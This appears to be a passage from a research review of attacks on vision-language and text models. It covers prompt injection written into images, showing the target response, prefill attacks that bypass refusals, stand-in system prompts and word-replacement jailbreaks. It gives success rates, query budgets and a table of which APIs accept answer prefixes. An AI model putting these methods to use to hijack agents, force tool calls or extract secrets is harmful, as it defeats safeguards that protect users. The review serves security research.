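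In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) more carefully separated reading a command from following it. They planted commands in documents, converted the pages into images and asked models a question about each document. One command was to add a marker after the answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied out this command from 91% of the documents when asked to, but carried it out on only 38%. GPT-5 nano copied out 52% of the commands and carried out none. When the user permitted such commands without repeating them, Gemini followed them every time, although the pages hadn't changed. Illegible text therefore can't explain most of its earlier failures to follow them.

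When typed instructions conflict with instructions in an image, models follow the typed ones much more often. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models one instruction of each kind, such as to write a sentence about a cat and to write one about a dog. The models followed either kind nearly every time when it was given alone. When the two conflicted, they followed the typed instruction between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the one in the image. Each model answered 420 such requests, so Kimi-K2.6 followed the instruction in the image only about once.

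Models probably follow typed injections more often than injections in images because of instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to carry out requests. Almost all of those requests are typed, while images appear mainly as things to describe. In Qwen3.5-9B, instruction tuning raised the success rate of typed injections from 2% to 69%, but raised the rate for injections in images only from 0% to 5%. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three other models on harmless instructions in images, injections in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. The gap could therefore shrink as developers train models to take instructions from screens.

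Models also process typed commands differently from commands written in an image. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B by blocking attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens. When they blocked attention to the tokens of a typed command, its success rate fell from 91% to zero. Blocking attention to the visual tokens that covered a command written in the image lowered its success rate only from 53% to 47%, because the image encoder had already spread information about the command across the page. The rate fell to zero only when they blocked attention to the whole page.

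### What a user's request changes

When the user asks nothing, an instruction written in an image doesn't have to compete with a user's request. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4-turbo photographs with no accompanying prompt and tried to make it output a fixed three-letter string. With clearly visible lettering, their 12 wordings succeeded 73% to 100% of the time. When the letters were coloured to blend into the background, the best version succeeded 64% of the time, and a version that blended each pixel separately never exceeded 10%. The attacker therefore has to choose between text that the model reads reliably and text that people are likely to miss. Nagaraja and colleagues report no test with human viewers, and the number of queries in their font-size experiment implies that it used only about 20 photographs.

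In an earlier study, *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) wrote an instruction in a white margin above each of 500 pictures while the user asked for something else. They counted a success only if the model ignored the user's task and did the attacker's correctly. The attack succeeded on 15.8% of pictures with GPT-4V, 6.6% with Gemini and less than 2% with three open models. The user's competing request probably explains much of the difference from 73% or more, because GPT-4V is closely related to GPT-4-turbo and the margin text was easy to read, though the attacker's tasks were also harder than writing three letters.

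The user's request affects the answer from the answer's first token. If a user asks how many people are in the dog photograph, the answer is very likely to open with "none" or "there", and the injection has to overcome that before any of the attacker's words can appear.

A planted task competes less with the user's task when the two are similar. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that use websites and computers. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 97% of email tests when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in 17% when the user had asked for summaries. *QuISE* (2026) likewise found that whether text in an image sways the answer depends largely on the text's relevance to the user's question. When the text is irrelevant to the question, its relevance to the picture makes little difference. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested 12 models on scenes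 that a wearable device might capture, found that an attack's success also depends on how well the text fits the scene. This may be compatible with the *QuISE* finding, since a false direction to the exit fits the scene and also answers a user who asks the way out.

The attack is easiest when the text in the image answers the user's question. In its main experiment, *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* asked LLaVA-Next-72B to choose the breed of a dog or cat from four options and wrote a wrong option in the picture. The lettering stayed within a perturbation budget, so it was hard to see at the smallest budget.

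| Perturbation budget | Written text, chosen breed given | Best transfer attack, chosen breed given |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Written text clearly outperformed the transfer attacks on these 500 images. But each transfer attack used only one surrogate, so the results don't show how written text compares with newer attacks that combine several encoders.

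### Showing the answer instead of describing the task

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen et al., September 2026) sets a much harder test. The user asks an ordinary question about a scanned document, such as the date on a form. The attacker controls only the image and wants a response unrelated to the question. In 100 tasks, the attacker tries to make the model call a particular tool with exact arguments. In another 100, the attacker tries to make it reveal a private detail that its system prompt tells it to keep secret.

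Most earlier written injections describe a goal and leave the model to work out the output. *Repeat-After-Me* puts the wanted response in the image and asks the model to begin with it. For example, to get the tag "fish" into a photo-tagging tool, an older injection would describe the tagging job, while this one would display the finished tool call. The model only has to copy the text, rather than accept a new task, plan it and fill in the arguments. It can also go on to answer the user, so the attacker's request conflicts less with the user's. If the attacker doesn't know the full response, for instance because it contains a private detail, the image shows only the opening words and the model supplies the rest.

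Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this change separately from the effects of refinement and of a stock of wordings that had worked before. Their results for tool calls are below.

| Attacked model | Task described | Response shown, one attempt | Previously successful wordings added | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% |
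| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% |
| Mean | 8.7% | 31.7% | 50.8% | 76.7% |

Showing the response raised the mean from 8.7% to 31.7% without any extra queries, but most of the gain came from the three open models. Their average rose from 8% to 49%, while the three commercial models' average rose from 9% to 14%. On GPT-5.5 the rate fell by three tasks out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

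The third column of results may overstate how well the attack would work on new tasks, because the final set of wordings came from attack runs that included the tasks tested here.

### What refinement added

Refinement produced the largest gains on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It repeatedly reworded the text in the image, using only the model's text answers as feedback and up to 1,600 queries per task. It extracted private details in 90% of tasks on Claude Opus 4.7, 99% on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at least 82% on each of the open models. Across both sets of tasks, the lowest success rate was 47% on the commercial models and 82% on the open ones.

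The gap between the two sets of tasks may be partly due to how success is measured, since a private detail counts as a success wherever it appears in the answer, while a tool call has to match exactly.

Successful searches were usually much shorter than the limit. The median was 17 rounds on Claude, 12 on GPT-5.5 and one on Gemini. At 32 queries per round, the Claude and GPT-5.5 medians come to roughly 540 and 380 queries. A customer could make this many queries far more easily than the 20,000 or more per image that HardPatch's settings imply.

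It's less clear how much of the final 47% on Claude and GPT-5.5 comes from showing the response, because Chen and colleagues refined only injections that do this. Descriptions of the task might also have improved a lot with the same 1,600 queries. The search also stops at its first success, and the main results don't show how often the successful image would work again on a service that picks tokens at random. With 100 tasks, the 47% also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

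Legibility mattered here too, but much less for Gemini than for Claude and GPT-5.5. When Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast until the strip of text nearly matched the page, success on tool calls fell from 47% to zero on both Claude and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini. Position also had a large effect. When the text was in the centre of the page instead of at the top, the rates were 18% on Claude, 0% on GPT-5.5 and 63% on Gemini. A person looking at the image would therefore have a fair chance of noticing an injection that works on Claude or GPT-5.5.

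An image can also make a typed injection stronger. In a simulated chat agent whose system prompt warned against outside instructions, refined text alone succeeded in 0% of tests on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text and image together succeeded in 90% and 100%, respectively. The attacker wrote the message and supplied the image, so the result doesn't show what an image can do when someone else writes the request.

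### Why earlier attacks scored so low

Chen and colleagues ran four other attacks on the same tasks. Written descriptions in the style of *VPI-Bench* did best on the commercial models, reaching 18% on Gemini's tool calls. CoTTA, which combines faint lettering with pixel changes, reached at most 10% on any model. The other two attacks, which relied entirely on gradients from surrogate models, scored 0% on every model and both sets of tasks.

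Three of these attacks had done far better in their original tests, which were easier. Cao and colleagues reported attack success rates of up to 100% against agents that work in a browser, but those agents could also read the planted text in the web page's code. Against agents that worked from screenshots, the rate was at most 51%, although those agents also had extra defences.

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the CoTTA attack on 100 pictures at a budget of 16/255. They asked each model for a caption and tried to make it produce a short, unrelated sentence instead. They report success on 74% of pictures with GPT-4o, 53% with GPT-5 and 7% with Claude 4.5. They describe this test as requiring the exact sentence, but they counted an output as a success if a judge rated its similarity above 0.3. The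 average rating on GPT-4o was 0.339, so the successes there averaged at most 0.46, even if every failure scored zero.

CoTTA came much closer to exact wording when the target could pass as an answer to the user's question. On 100 science questions about pictures, Ding and colleagues tried to make models reply that none of the options was right. The success rate on GPT-4o was 82% and the average rating was 0.820, so nearly all the successes must have been close to perfect matches. A faint injection can therefore produce exact words if they are few and suit the question, but these results don't show that it can produce a long tool call unrelated to the question.

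*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes the older of the two gradient-based attacks. The attack changed a single product image by at most 16/256 and steered web agents to a chosen goal in up to 67% of tests. The attackers sometimes had the weights of one of the agent's components. Typical goals were misreporting an item's colour or putting the item in the shopping cart. A match in meaning on a surrogate can be enough for such goals, because an agent can misreport a colour in many different sentences.

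Chen and colleagues built the other gradient-based attack themselves to check whether low image resolution or weak surrogates had caused the failure. It used the weights of three complete multimodal models, put no limit on the pixel changes and raised the probability of the exact target text under the user's real prompt. It still scored 0%, even though the surrogates included smaller versions of two of the attacked models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B.

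Long outputs are harder to force with an altered image because every token has to be right. Suppose a tool call takes 40 tokens, and the altered image makes each one 95% likely once the earlier ones are in place. The whole call then appears with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If small differences between the surrogate and the attacked model lower each token's probability to 80%, the probability of the whole call drops to about 1 in 7,500. Words written in the image make this easier because the model can copy them token by token.

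Zero successes in 100 tasks don't rule out an attack that occasionally works. The main results also don't include how often the altered images worked on the surrogate models. If they often failed there, part of the problem was the optimisation rather than the transfer.

### Unseen prompts and other models

The marketplace seller from the earlier example may know neither the shopper's question nor the model. Chen and colleagues tested their refined tool-call injections under both limitations.

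| Attacked model | Refined on this model and prompt | Same model, new image and prompt | Refined on Claude Opus 4.7 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 56% | 39% |

The injections kept about two thirds of their success when moved to a new image and prompt, and a little under half when moved to a different model. (The paper describes the second result as the share of injections successful on Claude that also worked elsewhere, but the 46% it prints for Gemini is 39 divided by Gemini's own 85.) On GPT-5.5, both transferred versions succeeded more often than an unrefined injection, which worked 6% of the time, so some of what the search finds works beyond the case it was prepared for.

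These results are most relevant to an outsider who can't see the victim's prompt but can open an account with the same model. Such an attacker would get tool calls in 30% to 56% of such tests, without any white-box or score access. However, all the tests placed the image in the user's turn. Many agents receive images from a tool, such as one that opens web pages, and Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well in that case because developers train models to give tool results less authority. They also didn't test any of the GPT-6 models, and the simple defences they tried lowered the attack's success unevenly.

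### Asking for an opening and fixing it

Chen and colleagues describe their method as controlling the opening of the response, although the image contains only a request for that opening. The model still generates every token and can begin by answering the user's question instead. Prefilling does control the opening, because those words are already in the sequence and the model can only continue from them.

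Let r be the wanted opening and s the rest of the target. From the product rule for the answer's tokens,

p(r, s | x′, c) = p(r | x′, c) × p(s | x′, c, r)

A written injection is meant to raise both the probability that the model begins its answer with r and the probability that it then completes the target. With prefilling, r is already there, so only the second probability matters. If a model would begin with r 5% of the time and then complete the target 90% of the time (invented figures), the injection would succeed in 4.5% of attempts and prefilling in 90%.

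The low one-attempt success rates on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 4% and 6%, show that a clearly written request for an opening is often not enough. Because the tests recorded only whether the complete tool call appeared, they don't show whether the models rarely began with the requested words or rarely finished the call after doing so. An attacker with text-only access could find out by counting how many answers start with the requested words, but the attack would still depend on the model writing them.

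## What does control over the start of the answer add?

With prefix control, the attacker fixes the first k tokens of the answer, r₁ to rₖ. The model then draws the next token from

p(yₖ₊₁ | x′, c, r₁, …, rₖ)

and continues from there as usual. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define prefix control in the same way for text models, which have no image x′.

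For example, an attacker could send a photograph of a dog, ask for a description and fix the opening as "The fish in this picture is". The model might continue with "orange", or with "actually a dog". Only the continuation counts as evidence, because the attacker wrote the word "fish". An attacker who fixed every token of a target text would always get that exact text, even though the model generated none of it.

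Fixing only part of a long target still makes the whole target much more likely to appear. In the earlier example of a 40-token tool call, with each token 80% likely, the whole call appeared about once in 7,500 attempts. If the attacker fixes the first 20 tokens, the model completes the call about once in 87 attempts.

An attacker who controls the start of the answer, or prefix, can choose an opening that makes the wanted continuation more likely. The attacker can also use the prefix to measure how probable a text already is under the model. This measurement matters most to someone with text-only access, because it recovers some of the probabilities that the service withholds.

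### Measuring a text one token at a time

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives a harmless example, a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for "ant". The customer writes the start of the answer, up to where the letter belongs, and limits the response to one token, so the model has to write the letter immediately. An attacker could do the same with the dog photograph, offering A for "dog" and B for "fish", then send the request 50 times and count the Bs. Without this fixed start, the answers might begin in many different ways, and the attacker would have to find the choice in each one.

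The gain is much larger for long targets. Suppose a target has 20 tokens, and each has a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it. The whole text has a probability of 0.5²⁰, so it appears about once in a million samples. An attacker who sends 1,000 ordinary queries has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

With prefix control, the attacker can sample each step separately:

1. Request one token 50 times and count how often it is the first token of the target.
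2. Fix that first token as the prefix, request the next token 50 times and count again.
3. Repeat until all 20 tokens have a count, then multiply the 20 shares.

Estimating 20 shares with 50 queries each takes 1,000 queries. Each share has a standard error of about 0.07, and their product is typically within a factor of two of the true value. Counting complete answers would take about 2.6 million queries to reach the same precision.

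The method works badly when one token is rare. A token with a probability of 0.02 has about a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the 50 samples, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. The estimated share for that step is then zero, and so is the product, however likely the other 19 tokens are. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 149 samples. For a token with a probability of 0.001, such as "fish" at the start of the earlier one-word example, it takes about 3,000.

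In attacks on images, the target answer is likely to be improbable mainly because of a single word. In "A fish in a glass bowl", for example, that word is "fish", and "bowl" follows easily once the answer begins "A fish in a glass". An attacker who supplies a prefix that stops just before "fish" still has to count a rare event. Sampling step by step therefore helps most when a target is improbable because it requires many moderately likely tokens to all appear.

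### From measuring an image to improving it

Measuring one altered photograph is practical, but an attacker who uses the results to guide a search has to measure many. The query stage that Zhao, Pang and colleagues ran in 2023 tried about 800 altered versions of each image. At 50 samples per token, measuring a 20-token target on every version would take 800,000 queries, and even a one-token target would take 40,000. The counts would also be noisy, because with 50 samples a share near 0.5 has a standard error of 7 percentage points, which would hide most differences between nearly identical images.

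An attacker who can also read token probabilities needs far fewer queries. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists options for fixing the start of an answer and for returning the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If the two options work together, the attacker needs only one request per step, which reduces the total in this example from 1,000 requests to 20. The target token must be among the 20 most likely, because the service reports any other token only as very unlikely. Controlling the start of the answer can therefore partly make up for missing token probabilities, but it takes about 50 times as many requests in this example.

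A prefix can also change what the attacker is measuring. On Claude 4.5 and earlier models, Anthropic's API responds to a prefix by turning off extended thinking, in which the model reasons before answering. A seller who tests on such a model learns how likely "fish" is when the model doesn't reason first, but the shopper's assistant may reason first.

Text-only access also hides where one token ends and the next begins. The attacker can count whole words instead, since the product rule works for words too, but has to decide whether a space belongs to the word before it or the word after it. (Anthropic's API rejects a prefix that ends in a space.)

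*Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used this kind of access, repeated sampling plus an answer prefix, to attack text models.

### How often prefixes get past refusals

The evidence on steering comes mostly from refusal tests, in which researchers send requests that a model should decline and check whether a prefix changes the outcome. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, September 2026) reports 1,800 such cases, covering 100 requests under each of six conditions on three models. The attacker has an ordinary customer's API access and knows the message format, but has no access to weights or gradients.

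They also tested inserted reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an attacker can try to supply that reasoning as well as the start of the answer.

| Answer prefix | Inserted reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| None | Yes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Same opening every time | No | 78% | 19% | 1% |
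| Same opening every time | Yes | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Opening matched to the request | No | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Opening matched to the request | Yes | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Inserted reasoning achieved nothing by itself, but it raised success on Gemini and DeepSeek when an answer prefix followed it. Matching the prefix to the request clearly helped on DeepSeek, where success without inserted reasoning rose from 19% to 56%. On Gemini, matched and unmatched prefixes differed by at most five points, which could be due to chance.

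Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in only 3 of its 600 cases, and in another 16 it began to comply but then stopped. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic says it evaluates susceptibility to prefilling, and they take the result as a sign that developers can fix the problem.

Gemini and Claude have no separate field for inserted reasoning, so Brůna and colleagues placed it inside the answer. The "reasoning alone" tests on those two models therefore already fixed a long stretch of text at the start of the output, yet the success rate stayed at 1% or below. Control over the first tokens isn't enough if the fixed text leaves the model free to change direction.

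Brůna and colleagues attribute the difference to how the fixed text ends. Their inserted reasoning ended with a complete sentence, after which many continuations are plausible, including a refusal. Their answer prefixes broke off mid-sentence, which leaves fewer plausible continuations. In the harmless example, a correction could follow "This picture shows a fish.", while "This picture shows a fish in a" makes "bowl" or "tank" much more likely. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't measure how probable the continuations were.

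The scoring is probably accurate enough for differences this large. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the attacked models, scored only the newly generated text in each answer. One of the researchers rescored 100 answers by hand and gave 92 of them the same score.

### Open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published the largest study of prefix attacks on open-weight models. It covers 50 models from six providers, 179 harmful requests and 23 kinds of prefix, each in five versions.

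A kind of prefix counted as successful on a request if at least one of its five versions worked according to both judge models. On six large recent models, the best single kind succeeded on more than 90% of requests for four of the models, 74% for GLM-4.7 and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. When success with any of the 115 prefixes counted, the rate approached 100% for nearly every model and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

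These rates are not directly comparable with those of Brůna and colleagues, who made one attempt per request and condition. If each of five versions of a prefix worked independently 20% of the time, at least one would work 67% of the time. Repetition also helps an attacker who has no prefix. When Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefix, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefixes can add at most 17 percentage points on that model.

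Success depended heavily on the choice of prefix. Averaged over the six models, a generic opening succeeded on 19.6% of requests, a version of that opening that mentioned the request on 47.1%, and the best kind of prefix on 73.7%. This agrees with what Brůna and colleagues found on DeepSeek.

Success also depended on where the fixed prefix went. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, prefixes at the start of the reasoning succeeded on 25% of requests, even when a request counted as a success if any one prefix worked. Prefixes at the start of the final answer, with no reasoning before it, succeeded on at least 99%.

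On several other reasoning models, the harmful text appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed in the answer. Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successes, which makes sense if the attacker runs the model and can read everything it generates. A customer of a service that hides the reasoning would see only the refusal.

A person with the weights can also change the model itself. Other people had edited three of these models to remove refusals, and the edited versions complied with 78% to 98% of the requests. The original models complied at roughly the same rate when the attacker could use every prefix. Prefixes therefore mainly save effort for a person with the weights, and add more for a customer who has no weights but can use an interface that accepts prefixes.

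### Why the first tokens matter so much

The usual explanation is that refusal training mostly affects the first tokens of an answer. It makes a refusal very likely immediately after a harmful request. If the answer has already begun cooperatively, a refusal becomes less likely, and the model may have had little training in stopping partway. Struppek and colleagues call such training shallow, citing work by Xiangyu Qi and others. A model trained this way can refuse almost all harmful requests made in the ordinary way and still comply most of the time when an attacker writes a cooperative opening for its answer.

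The explanation fits Gemini 3 Flash Preview well and Claude Haiku 4.5 badly, so it describes the behavior of some models rather than a necessary property of generating text token by token. Even DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes recovered. When given the same opening every time and no inserted reasoning, it began to comply and then stopped in 22% of cases, slightly more than the 19% in which it complied fully.

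### Would a prefix make a model misdescribe an image?

Almost all of this evidence comes from text-only requests, and most of it is about refusals. Few tests, if any, combine an answer prefix with an image.

Making a model call a dog a fish is a different problem from getting past a refusal, because the image, rather than training to refuse, makes the word "fish" unlikely. The model can draw on the visual tokens at every step of the answer, so after a prefix that mentions a fish, it may produce a few consistent words and then correct itself. A 99% success rate against refusals is therefore weak evidence of how often a prefix would produce a false description.

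The closest evidence on ordinary answers comes from Struppek and colleagues, who used mathematics problems to test whether prefixes damage a model's abilities. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the problems. Without a reasoning stage, almost every kind of prefix lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy with most kinds. None of these prefixes pushed the model toward a particular wrong answer, but the results suggest that a prefix does more harm when it also prevents the model from reasoning.

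Resistance measured on text may not carry over to images either. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) tested disguised requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that resisted nearly every prefix. One disguise succeeded 40.9% of the time in visual form and 10.7% in an equivalent text form. This gap shows that the model's behaviour on text is a poor guide to its behaviour on images. However, the attacks worked by disguising the request, so they don't show that a prefix would also work when an image is present.

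A simple, direct test would be to ask a model to describe a clean dog photograph and one altered to resemble a fish. Researchers could request each description with no prefix, with a neutral opening such as "The animal in this picture is", and with an opening that mentions a fish. Scoring only the continuation would show whether the altered pixels and the opening reinforce each other. Using the same openings with a real fish photograph would give a rough ceiling.

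### Which interfaces still accept a prefix?

Whether a customer can use a prefix depends on the provider, the model and sometimes the address the request is sent to. The entries for Claude and DeepSeek below come from the companies' current documentation. Those for Gemini and OpenAI come from Brůna and colleagues, who reported the problem to the affected providers in May 2026, so those interfaces may have changed since the tests.

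| Model and interface | Accepts an answer prefix? |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 and earlier | Yes, unless the platform has retired the model |
| Later Claude models | No, the request returns an error |
| DeepSeek | Yes, as a beta feature |
| Gemini 3, Google's own interface | No |
| Gemini 3, Google's OpenAI-compatible interface | Yes |
| OpenAI's chat and responses interfaces | No, they ignore the supplied opening |
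| Open-weight models on the user's own computer | Yes |

The two Gemini entries show that a provider can block prefixes in one interface while still accepting them in another for the same model. Brůna and colleagues ran their tests through the compatible interface because Google's own interface no longer accepted prefixes.

Fewer Claude models that accept a prefix remain available as Anthropic retires older ones. It has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and marked Claude Opus 4.5 for retirement, and the recommended replacements for both reject prefixes. Partner platforms set their own retirement dates.

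Lists organised by provider can hide these differences. LiteLLM is software that forwards requests to many companies' models. Its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting the feature, but most of Anthropic's current models no longer do.

The older Claude models and DeepSeek are the most relevant commercial options for image-based attacks because both companies' interfaces accept images. Anthropic's list of restrictions on prefixes doesn't include images. DeepSeek's reference describes image input and prefixes in the same interface but doesn't specify whether one request can contain both. Its guide, *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, uses a prefix to make the model begin its answer with a block of Python code.

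DeepSeek also lets customers supply the beginning of the model's reasoning. Anthropic instead returns reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with the next message. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 by default rejects a request containing such a block if the customer has changed the earlier conversation.

Where an interface doesn't accept a prefix for the answer, attackers have tried to imitate one inside the user's message. *Virtual Context* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on older text models and found that it mostly raised the success of existing attacks.

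Attackers can still make some measurements without prefixes. Anthropic recommends structured outputs as a replacement, which can restrict a value to a fixed list of options. An attacker could allow only "dog" and "fish", repeat the request and count the answers, much as in the multiple-choice example. The counts would give a rough comparison between the two words, but not the probability of a 20-token text, because the attacker could no longer fix the earlier tokens.

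Customers can also still write Claude's earlier answers in a conversation, as long as the last message isn't one of them. These invented answers don't set any of the wording of the next answer, but the model uses them as context when generating it.

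## What do placeholders and stand-in context add?

"Placeholder context" has no settled meaning. Researchers replace missing or withheld content in at least three ways, and each does something different for an attacker.

| Use | What is missing | Does the attacked model receive the placeholder? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | A request, because the user typed nothing | Yes |
| Stand-in prompt | A user's or developer's prompt that the attacker can't see | No, the attacker uses it only while preparing the attack |
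| Neutral symbol | A word, which the model infers from its surroundings | Yes |

None of these gives the attacker scores or gradients from the attacked model. An attacker who sees only generated text can use all three, although preparing an attack with a stand-in prompt usually also requires a surrogate model.

### Empty prompts

An empty prompt, like the one Ai and colleagues use for captioning, gives the attacker no information but leaves one less thing to guess. If a shopper uploads the dog photograph without typing a question, a seller who tested the photograph without a prompt has tested the right case.

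The model may still receive other text. For example, the company behind a shopping assistant can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that its software adds to every request without showing the shopper. A success rate measured with an empty prompt may also not hold once shoppers ask questions.

### Preparing an attack with stand-in prompts

A seller who expects questions can write a set C of plausible ones, such as "What animal is this?" and "What is in the picture?", and alter the photograph to work on average across all of them. With the weights of a surrogate model, the loss for a target text t becomes

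L(x′) = (1/|C|) × Σ −log p(t | x′, c), summed over the prompts c in C

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes an attack on refusals that uses stand-in prompts. At each step, it picks one prompt at random from a small set and adjusts the image to make the same answer more likely. The attack needs model weights, and one version adds up the losses of three models (Phi, Llama and Qwen) so that the image might also work on others. An attacker who doesn't know the user's prompt needs the stand-in prompts, and one who also lacks the attacked model's weights needs the substitute models too.

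A system prompt is harder to guess than a shopper's question because it is usually longer and specific to one product. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a wrong guess weakens CrossInject, an attack that makes an AI agent abandon its assigned task and do another. One of the paper's agents writes recipes from photographs of ingredients, and the other writes poems about photographs of landscapes. In the tests described below, the attacker wanted the agents to judge the sentiment of a text instead.

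CrossInject has three parts. The attacker plants the new instruction in a document that the agent reads. The attacker also alters the photograph, within a budget of 16/255, so that its embeddings from four surrogate encoders are close to those of a generated picture of the new task. Finally, the attacker adds a string of text to the user's command.

The system prompt matters only for the string. A search on a surrogate language model, Llama-3.1-8B, looks for the string C′ that minimises

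−log p(T | S, d, C′)

where d is the planted instruction, T is a cooperative opening for the answer and S is the agent's system prompt. The attacker can't see S, so GPT-4 writes a substitute from a description of the agent's role. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 assume that the agent was strongly defended.

### How much was the real system prompt worth?

To find out, they also prepared strings with the real system prompts. Every column below includes the planted instruction and the altered photograph, and only the string changes.

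| Agent and model | No string | Random string | Real system prompt | Guessed system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, Qwen2-VL | 50.0% | 62.3% | 88.0% | 97.0% |
| Recipes, Phi-3.5-vision | 81.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| Poems, Qwen2-VL | 78.0% | 69.0% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Poems, Phi-3.5-vision | 76.0% | 43.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Mean | 71.3% | 59.8% | 90.3% | 90.3% |

For the 50.0% in the first row, the attacker left out the string, but the agent still ran with its real system prompt, as it did in every test.

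The guess beat the real prompt in the first row, but the real prompt did better by 2 to 5 points in the other three, including both tests on Phi-3.5-vision. The means over all four rows are identical. Wang and colleagues write that the real prompt was 3.0 points better on average, but that figure matches only the three rows in which it won.

Guessing therefore didn't make the attack less successful on average. It's less clear that a guess can work better than the real context. With 100 test items, the nine-point lead in the first row has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the search for a string also involves luck. If the lead is real, the assumption of strong defences may explain it, because a string prepared against a difficult system prompt could be stronger than an easier one requires.

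The choice of surrogate mattered much more than knowing the system prompt. With the guessed prompt in both cases, replacing Llama-3.1-8B with the older Llama-2-7B lowered the mean from 90.3% to 69.5%, slightly below the result with no string. An attacker who has to test strings on a different model may therefore gain little from knowing the exact wording of the system prompt.

The comparison doesn't include, as a control, a string prepared with no system prompt or with one written for an unrelated agent. The results therefore show that a good guess at the system prompt works as well as the real one, but not that either works better than ignoring the system prompt. The random strings did worse than no string in three rows out of four, which shows only that the wording of the string matters.

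### What else CrossInject needs

CrossInject needs no scores or gradients from the attacked model, and the attacker can prepare it without reading any of the model's answers. But the attacker must control far more of the input than the marketplace seller, who can alter a photograph but can't normally add text to a shopper's command or plant a document among the shopper's files. An attacker could more realistically plant the instruction on a web page that the agent might read. The attacker must also know roughly what the agent is for.

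The altered photograph and the string contributed about equally. Averaged over the four rows, the planted instruction alone succeeded in 49% of tests. The success rate rose to 71% with the photograph added, 72% with the string added, and 90% with both. An older attack that relied on the image alone scored 0% on every agent and task. So the altered photograph made the agents more likely to follow an instruction they could also read, but the results don't show that it could convey the instruction by itself.

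The 97.0% is also close to a best case. When the attacker's task was to edit a text, CrossInject succeeded on the same agent in 38.3% of tests. When the sentiment task was planted in a web page instead of a document, it succeeded in 61.0%. A test counted as a success if a judge model decided that the agent had done the attacker's task; the agent did not have to produce words the attacker had chosen.

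### Words replaced in images

A neutral symbol works differently, because the attacked model has to infer what it stands for. Suppose someone edits the cover of *The Old Man and the Sea* to read "The Old Man and the X", keeping the original lettering and fishing boat. A model that knows the book can infer that X means "Sea". If a user asks what colour X usually is, the model may answer "blue", although the word "sea" appears in neither the picture nor the question.

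In their May 2026 study, Azulay and colleagues replaced words on book covers, film posters, signs and headlines to test whether models would infer them and then carry out requests they should refuse. The study covered 159 requests and 308 replaced words. The attacker needs only image-editing tools and access to the model's text output, but has to write the prompt as well as supply the images.

The success rates below are for whole requests. In the last column, the clues came from sentences instead of pictures.

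| Attacked model | Pictures, one attempt | Pictures, best of five | Sentences, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 12.9% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.9% | 32.8% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.6% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
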